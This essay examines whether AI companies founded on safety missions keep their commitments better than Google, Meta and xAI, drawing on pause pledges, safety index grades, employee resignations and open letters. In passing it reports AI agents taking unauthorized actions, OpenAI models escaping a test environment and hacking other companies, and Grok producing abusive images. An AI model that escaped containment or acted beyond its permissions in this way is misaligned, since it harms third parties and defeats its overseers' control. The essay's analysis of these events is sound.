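Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026. On 5 June, it first called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier laboratories, warning that self-improving AI could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, according to The Next Web.

By September Amodei was more insistent. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He also wanted democratic governments to work with the industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic adopted the first measure without waiting for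 anyone else.

On 30 November he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier AI development. He still considered a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic had also begun to slow down on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it disclosed in July. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before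 returning to its old work.

Amodei revealed in his November essay that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). After training each model that advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

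Anthropic's supporters can make a strong case from these events. The company paused even after withdrawing its promise to do so, and gave up weeks of progress in a race where Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". He now asks for laws that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, as GovAI's researchers said the company should do if it believed its own argument about competitors. On this view, the old policy was a clumsy attempt to commit in advance to what Anthropic has since done when it judged the circumstances called for it.

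Critics can point out that Anthropic chose the length and terms of every delay itself. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested the law might require. The company released a leading model in the same week as the June call for restraint. The November essay came less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when it had already raised its money. Rules written with the leading companies' help might also burden smaller competitors more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

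In April Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that significantly hurt the company. The six-week delay may not be long enough to count, but it comes closer than anything Anthropic had done by April. A delay that let a less careful competitor overtake Anthropic would be a clearer test, but the RSP no longer requires one.

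## Google, Meta and xAI compared with the laboratories founded on safety

Google, Meta and xAI are a better comparison for Anthropic and OpenAI than tobacco and oil companies, which sold very different products under different laws. All three build the same kind of models as Anthropic and OpenAI, compete with them for researchers and have faced some of the same demands from governments, but none began as a safety organisation. If a founding mission improves a company's conduct, Anthropic and OpenAI should behave better than these rivals.

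The groups overlap, however. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had founders who worried about safety before they sold it, and Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI. Meta is the only one of the three without such a history.

### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

Google made its best-known promise about AI after its staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help choose targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end Google's part in the programme, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It published its AI Principles days later, on 7 June, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to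 Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

The principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose went against international law and human rights. They also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

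Google's principles might not have excluded Project Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage does not injure anyone, but the principles also covered technology that would "directly facilitate" injury, so Google could have argued either way. Google called the principles "concrete standards" but reserved the right to adapt its approach as it learned.

On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the whole list of AI applications it would not pursue. Asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). The change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Political convenience may have played a part, but Google's competitors were also loosening their restrictions.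 OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work (Bloomberg, *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). Nearly 600 employees had just signed a letter opposing the deal. The contract allows any lawful purpose, though it includes a statement that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent the government from doing something lawful.

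Google still showed some restraint in February 2026, when it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. It seems to distinguish between building a particular weapon and selling a general model to an army. On a classified network, though, Google can't see whether its model is helping to build a weapon.

Google's weapons pledge lasted almost seven years, much longer than the two years and five months for which Anthropic kept its general promise to pause. Google earned most of its money from advertising, so turning down weapons work cost it little, and it gave up the pledge once military AI had become a serious market. A long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. The difference in duration therefore doesn't show that promises made under pressure are more durable.

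### The conditions DeepMind's founders set

DeepMind's history is closer to that of Ben & Jerry's. Demis Hassabis, its longtime chief executive, met his co-founder Shane Legg at a lecture on AI safety. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they made safety a formal condition of the deal, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons and to have an independent committee oversee the deployment of AGI.

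DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for years over greater independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) explains that these structures made little financial sense to Google, which had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work instead, but most of its members would be Google executives. Such a board can give useful advice, but it lacks the independence the founders had asked for.

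The condition on weapons did not hold either. Mallaby concedes that Hassabis has compromised on it, and little of it remains under the 2026 contract. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and ways to oversee military use. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner is a critic of the deal who resigned over it, and he warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

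In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair. His successor as head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), several engineers said they feared the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

Outsiders could eventually read the Ben & Jerry's founders' contract in court papers. Google and DeepMind never published theirs, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether Google broke a binding term, renegotiated it or had only ever given an assurance. Hassabis told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. He blamed a race, now including China, that makes it hard for a laboratory to slow down alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its RSP, even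 though its founders had not sold control of their company as Hassabis had.

### When Meta and xAI published safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before governments and AI companies met at a summit in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. xAI published a draft on the summit's opening day, but the draft applied only to future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took six, and critics drew attention to the missed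 deadline in the meantime.

The two laboratories founded on safety therefore acted at least a year before Meta and xAI, and without a government deadline. This is probably the clearest difference between the groups, although Google DeepMind also acted before the Seoul summit. Acting early did not make the promises last. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened their commitments to pause.

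Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Having a framework therefore no longer counts as corporate social responsibility in the sense of doing more than the law requires, and what the framework contains matters more than when a company published it.

Reviewers for the institute praised Meta's analysis of how people might misuse its models, but found it inadequate on chemical and biological weapons. They also criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over releases. They found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework, but no auditor for the company and no one with defined authority to act when a model crosses a threshold. They therefore called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

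### xAI and its founder's warnings

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He announced xAI less than four months later, arguing that an AI built to seek the truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, which many AI companies opposed.

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has expressed concern about AI, but that has not been enough to make the company careful. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They criticised it over reports that its chatbot, Grok, had generated sexual images of children on a large scale and helped users to "nudify" pictures of real people. They also noted a gap between what Musk says about AI policy and what xAI says and does, since the company is silent on most policy questions.

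One reply is that xAI never really had a safety mission, only a founder with opinions about safety. This has some merit, since xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, and it had no counterpart to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. But accepting it narrows the claim about founding missions to one about the structures and staff a company builds, rather than its founder's convictions.

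### Two attempts to grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

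Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a more mechanical method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The questions were based on eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023, on subjects such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

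| Company | Index score, July 2025 | Index score and grade, July 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Governance, 2026 | White House commitments met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | C | C | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | 76.7% (Google as a whole) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | D- | D+ | 66.7% |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | F | F | Not among the 16 companies |

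The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute has changed some indicators and reviewers since then, so small differences between editions mean little. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. For the first time, xAI declined to answer the survey. Three Chinese companies and the French company Mistral scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

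The laboratories founded on safety take the top two places in both rankings, but their margins over Google are small. In the White House study, Anthropic met 24 of the 30 requirements and Google met 23. In the index, OpenAI's score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the same grade for current harms, the area the institute intended to cover results rather than promises.

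The two laboratories also look worse in the details of the White House study than in its totals. Google was one of only two companies to meet the requirement to empower their trust and safety teams, because it showed that these teams had a role in launches and the power to block malicious users. OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet this requirement. Anthropic was, however, the only company to disclose a programme for detecting threats from insiders.

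### What the grades measure

Both methods depend heavily on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures, so a company scored zero for work it didn't disclose but could score a point for describing its good intentions well. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. They also gave full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound to companies that made no models producing either, including Anthropic, whose models produced text.

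The Future of Life Institute uses journalism and benchmark tests, but it can't verify most company claims and assumes that official company reports are truthful. One of the six areas it grades, information sharing, directly measures disclosure. Averaging the letter grades for the other five gives Anthropic 2.40, OpenAI 1.98, Google DeepMind 1.80, Meta 1.00 and xAI 0.34. The order stays the same, so credit for openness alone does not explain it. However, this calculation removes only part of the influence of disclosure, because reviewers also relied on published documents to judge risk assessment and safety frameworks.

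The comparison is also partly circular, because reviewers assessing governance considered whether a company's legal structure commits it to put safety before profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have such structures because of their founding missions, so part of their higher scores reflects only that they have a mission. A test of whether missions improve conduct should exclude that indicator.

Some critics also doubt the reviewers' impartiality. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates of action against catastrophic risk, which Anthropic talks about more than most companies do. Mistral complained that the method penalises developers who release their models for anyone to inspect and modify. The institute also has ties to companies at the top and bottom of the ranking. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led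 Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Outsiders set the grades, and xAI failed despite Musk's donation, but Tallinn's investment is still relevant when considering Anthropic's first place.

The grades still have some value, because the reviewers were harsh on Anthropic where they thought it deserved it. Its C+ is a poor mark for a company that exists to make AI safe. The reviewers also gave it a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe, said its retreat from the pause commitment had undermined safety frameworks everywhere, and criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran.

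### Whether the founding mission explains the difference

Two companies are far too few to establish a general effect, and the result also depends on which companies count as founded on safety. Counting DeepMind makes the founding mission look more influential, because companies founded on safety then hold the top three places in the index, but counting xAI as well makes it look much less so.

The companies also differ in their products and customers, which affects their records. Reviewers marked Meta down for harm to children, citing a $375 million jury finding, but Meta runs social networks that billions of people use and Anthropic does not. Grok could produce indecent pictures because xAI gave it an image generator. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it has had fewer chances to fail in these ways.

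In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which leading developers share safety practices, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Microsoft, which was not founded with a mission about AI, scored 73.3%. Large AI developers may score well because they have the staff to write reports and because they attract more attention from regulators.

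Google DeepMind scored well above xAI and Meta on safety, although in August 2026 Google's best released model trailed theirs in independent tests that Nolan cites. This doesn't fit very well with the related suggestion that the companies with the most capable models take the most care because their models are the most dangerous. DeepMind's long history of safety research, which goes back to its founders, is a more likely explanation for its score.

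The Pentagon provided a fairer test in early 2026, because it asked several companies for nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for any lawful purpose without further limits, while OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed. Altman later apologised for OpenAI's deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock told Nolan that, based on the available terms, OpenAI seemed to have secured a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google had none.

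That puts the companies in roughly the order a believer in founding missions would predict, but the important difference is between Anthropic, which refused, and everyone else. OpenAI was also founded to benefit humanity, yet it accepted the same broad terms as Google, so a founding mission is not enough to make a company refuse.

Anthropic's mission may only partly explain why it held out. It was younger than OpenAI, and its founders still ran it. Many of its employees had also joined because of its promises about safety, and might have left if it had given way. Google's staff objected too, but Google could survive their departure much more easily.

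## Safety-minded staff as recruits and as a check on AI companies

Employees who share a company's mission may accept lower pay, work harder or turn down jobs at its rivals in return for working on something they believe in. This gives the company a financial reason to stick to that mission, and it means the company employs people who might notice and object if it didn't.

### Experiments on pay, recruitment and cheating

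Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, studied pay by hiring people who did not know they were in an experiment. She posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, and asked 434 Americans for the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute job. Workers who had first read about the company's gifts to charity asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents, a difference of 11% that was only marginally significant. The difference was largest among workers with perfect approval ratings, who wanted about 7 cents more than other workers if they had not read about the gifts, but less than 1 cent more if they had.

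In a second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, where freelancers bid for larger pieces of work. Applicants who read that the start-up wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the others bid $131. This gap of about $58, or 44%, comes from only 79 bids, and it shrank to around $30 when Burbano left out the most extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the workers. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may have impressed some applicants. Even so, the start-up attracted much lower bids by stating its intentions, without describing anything it had done.

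Burbano's survey of the Mechanical Turk workers offers a possible reason. Those who took the company's charity as a sign that it would treat them well asked for less money. If that is the main reason, even quite selfish people will work for less at a company that seems decent, so accepting lower pay doesn't prove that a worker shares the company's mission.

Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a data-entry firm to study recruitment. They advertised in 12 American cities and randomly offered more than 1,100 job seekers either $11 or $15 an hour. Some received four extra sentences explaining that the firm served charitable clients at cost. This message raised the number of applications by about 24%, compared with 32% for the higher wage. The people this message attracted were also faster and more accurate, and the researchers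 estimated that their work cost about a quarter less per unit.

But advertising a good cause can make workers behave worse. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that 24% more of them shirked when the firm promoted its good works. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers deliberately made cheating easy by paying part of the wages in advance. Workers could take the money and do nothing, or report that an image they were supposed to transcribe was unreadable. List and Momeni attribute the result to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do some harm. Employees who believe their AI laboratory is the responsible one might likewise feel less need to question its decisions, though the workers in this experiment cheated their employer, not the public.

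Workers also care why a company does good. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier argue that workers treat a firm's good works as a sign of what kind of firm it is, and that these works can backfire if the firm seems to be using them for profit.

All these jobs were short and modestly paid, and none was at a company founded for a social purpose. The experiments show that a good cause can save an employer money, but we can't infer from them how much pay an AI engineer would give up for one.

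### An invented example: the $100 million discount

Suppose a laboratory employs 500 engineers, and each accepts $200,000 a year less in pay because they believe in its safety mission. The laboratory saves $100 million a year as long as they keep believing in it.

Suppose also that keeping the mission, by holding back models that aren't ready, costs $60 million a year in lost sales. Only appearing to keep it, with a well-publicized safety team that has little power, costs $10 million. If the engineers can't tell the difference, a company that cares only about money will choose the appearance and be $50 million better off.

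If there is a probability *p* that the engineers find out, and they would all then demand full pay, the appearance costs $10 million plus *p* × $100 million on average. Keeping the mission is then cheaper only if *p* is above one half. If keeping the mission cost more than $110 million, the appearance would be cheaper even if the engineers were certain to find out.

Employees can therefore keep a purely commercial company honest only up to the value of the pay they give up. This check may weaken as a laboratory grows, because delaying a product that earns billions costs far more than delaying one that earns millions, while the savings on pay may not grow nearly as fast. Engineers can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and their departure could cost the company much more than higher salaries would.

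### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director and now regretted it, also signed. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

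OpenAI's staff have exercised more power over an AI company than any other group of employees, and they used it against the people whose job was to put the mission before investors.

The employees may have cared at least as much about the mission as about money. They wrote that the board had undermined the mission and had never given them written evidence for its allegations. They also said the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors could defend that view, since a nonprofit founded to benefit humanity might do so by closing a dangerous business, but most employees would dislike hearing it about their own company.

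However, the employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed along with the company. An employee might therefore have signed to save the mission or to save the share sale. Colleagues could also see who had not signed.

### Departures and exit agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led a team responsible for keeping AI under control once it became much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured when it made the promise. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). OpenAI then dissolved the team.

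The news site Vox reported that month that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. They were also barred from mentioning that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from it.

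The agreements hid information in a way that was hard to notice, because outsiders could not tell whether a researcher who left quietly had no complaint or had a serious one but could not afford to voice it. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its own severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to stop using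 agreements that barred criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, the same week that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI. Both published statements about their concerns, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*.

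Sharma's letter drew more attention because he wrote that the world was "in peril", though he meant a series of connected crises and not only AI. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Business Today, 2026; Semafor, *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’*, 2026).

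Fifteen days later Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. The passages that newspapers quoted from Sharma's letter don't mention that decision, and Sharma may have been referring to something else.

Jacob Coxon's resignation that September had a much larger effect. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

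Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. That is good evidence that he was sincere, and it makes his warning hard to dismiss as promotion for the company. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation is therefore very little evidence that Anthropic had broken a promise.

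Three Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Anthropic deserves some credit for employing people who feel able to say this. But its own leaders often warn about the dangers of AI, so these employees were not straying far from the company's public position. An employee who revealed that a particular release had broken company policy would test Anthropic's tolerance more.

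### Open letters across rival companies

Employees of competing laboratories have also tried to act together. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when their protests helped end the company's part in Project Maven.

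A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this research. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134 names, including Coxon's. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a rough estimate, using LinkedIn staff numbers, of how many people at each company signed.

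| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind, with other Google signatories | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's, as one would expect if its mission attracts people who worry about AI. But Anthropic's management also supported the letter more visibly, and Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it.

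Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was hardly a revolt against management. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff made a specific demand of their own board and threatened to leave if it refused.

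Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile, because fewer people would have signed a blunter letter.

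Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 signed anonymously. Some may simply have wanted privacy. But if nearly a quarter withheld their names from a letter that two of the main employers endorsed, far fewer people would probably publicly sign one that their employer opposed.

### Why the check is weak

Shares give employees a reason to want their company to grow quickly. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing that could have valued it at close to $2 trillion. An employee who slows down a release may reduce the value of their own shares, and one who leaves early may lose shares that have not yet vested. Wealth can also make employees more independent, since those who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign. Newer employees probably face the most financial pressure because they have the most left to lose.

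Confidentiality is a problem even without a ban on criticism. AI companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses and methods that competitors would like to copy. A former employee can usually say that a company is reckless but may not be free to publish the test results that would prove it. The company can then disagree, and the public has to decide whether to trust the employee.

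Companies also end up with employees who broadly agree with them. Few people join Anthropic if they think nobody should build frontier AI, and those who come to think so tend to leave. Suppose 20 people in a team of 100 would object to a dangerous release. If ten of them resign in protest, the share of objectors falls from 20% to 11%, and the next objection is easier to ignore. Marks's remark about senior staff suggests that the people who stay are still worried, but they have accepted the argument for building the technology.

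People who leave also lose the ability to argue in meetings, see unreleased models or refuse to do a piece of work. In exchange they can speak to the public, but they can't count on anyone listening. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Leike's post received 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, although Leike was far more senior than Coxon. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from timing, because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and perhaps from luck in how posts spread online.

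### Whether to join a laboratory at all

Some people who worry about AI think that others like them should not work for AI companies. Safety researchers make models more reliable and so easier to sell. Their reputations also help the company, because regulators and recruits may assume that a laboratory full of respected safety researchers must be careful, even if its managers overrule those researchers whenever a deadline approaches.

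The usual reply is that the company would otherwise hire somebody who cares less about safety. On this view, a recruit should count only the difference they make compared with that person. If a careful engineer would catch eight serious flaws in a model and the likely replacement would catch six, the careful engineer should count only the two extra flaws.

That reply is strongest for one person deciding alone. A company can easily replace one engineer, but it would struggle to replace several hundred, as OpenAI's directors discovered. The experiment by Hedblom and colleagues also suggests that a company without a good cause would have fewer and less productive applicants. Coxon challenged the reply by asking other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. AI companies use the same reasoning when they say that a less responsible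 competitor would take their place. If everyone accepts this reasoning, no one will stop, even if they would all prefer to.

The reply also assumes that the company acts on what its safety staff find. If managers release the model regardless, catching the two extra flaws helps nobody, while the company still benefits from the careful engineer's reputation. A recruit who hopes to make a laboratory safer should therefore care more about whether the safety team can delay a release than about who else might take the job.

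Researchers who leave one laboratory can stay in the field by joining another, as Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he was still working when he signed "Pacing the Frontier". Moves like his reward the company that seems more careful and give its rivals a reason to improve, as Amodei hopes. But they also supply a frontier developer with talented staff, and they encourage real caution only if researchers can tell from outside which company is more careful.

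## Telling safety-washing from drift, compromise and disagreement

A recruit who wants to join the most careful laboratory has to judge laboratories mainly by their public statements, and will eventually find a statement that doesn't match a laboratory's conduct. Its leaders may have meant to mislead people, but they may also have gradually drifted from their commitments, deliberately compromised, or sincerely concluded that their critics are wrong about safety. Outsiders can sometimes tell which explanation is right, but less often than the confident public debate suggests.

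### Two goals and several masters

*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) argues that an organisation pursuing a social mission through business has to perform well on both social and commercial goals and answer to several groups that want different things. It drifts when one goal starts to take priority over the other. Revenue has an advantage because a laboratory can count it every quarter, while there is no agreed measure of how much safer the laboratory has made the world.

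The danger of drift is greatest when an organisation earns its money from the same activity that serves its mission. Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, give the example of a private school in Berlin that charges better-off families and teaches poorer children free. Such a school could end up with far more well-off pupils than its founders intended, without anybody deciding to turn poorer ones away. Anthropic has the same structure, because it sells the models it does its safety research on.

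Wolf and Mair collect three causes of drift from earlier research: conflicting outside expectations, dependence on one kind of funder, and growth or restructuring. Dependence on funders causes drift because unhappy investors can take their money elsewhere, while the people an organisation is supposed to help often have no way to leave. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, who cannot leave, whereas its investors made restructuring a condition of their 2024 funding. This is unusually clear evidence of pressure from funders, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders were innocent, since they sought the money and accepted the condition.

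An organization can try to separate the two goals by having a business make money and a charity spend it, but Wolf and Mair doubt that this works for long, because the two halves tend to diverge. OpenAI's December 2024 plan moved toward this structure, and the separate charity could have done a great deal of good without making AGI any safer.

Wolf and Mair are also sceptical about legal forms. They cite studies of European social enterprises in which for-profit companies added a nonprofit arm mostly to signal that they still cared about their mission. Having public benefit corporation status or a controlling foundation is therefore weak evidence against drift unless someone uses the powers it provides.

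### Promises that run ahead of conduct

Sometimes a company's claims exceed its conduct from the first day. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue in *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020) that this can do some good, though most people consider it a fault. They first made the case in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They use "aspirational talk" to mean descriptions of an organisation that its practices can't yet live up to.

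The argument is roughly that once a company announces an ideal, its employees and the public begin to expect the company to live up to it, and critics quote the announcement whenever it falls short. Managers start to see themselves as people who hold the ideal, and eventually find it easier to change what the company does than to keep explaining why it hasn't changed. An executive interviewed by the researcher Lisa Koep called public statements a "commitment device", according to Emerald Publishing.

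Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy would work this way, as what it called an "internal forcing function". In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that did not yet exist, and it credits the policy with the classifiers it later built.

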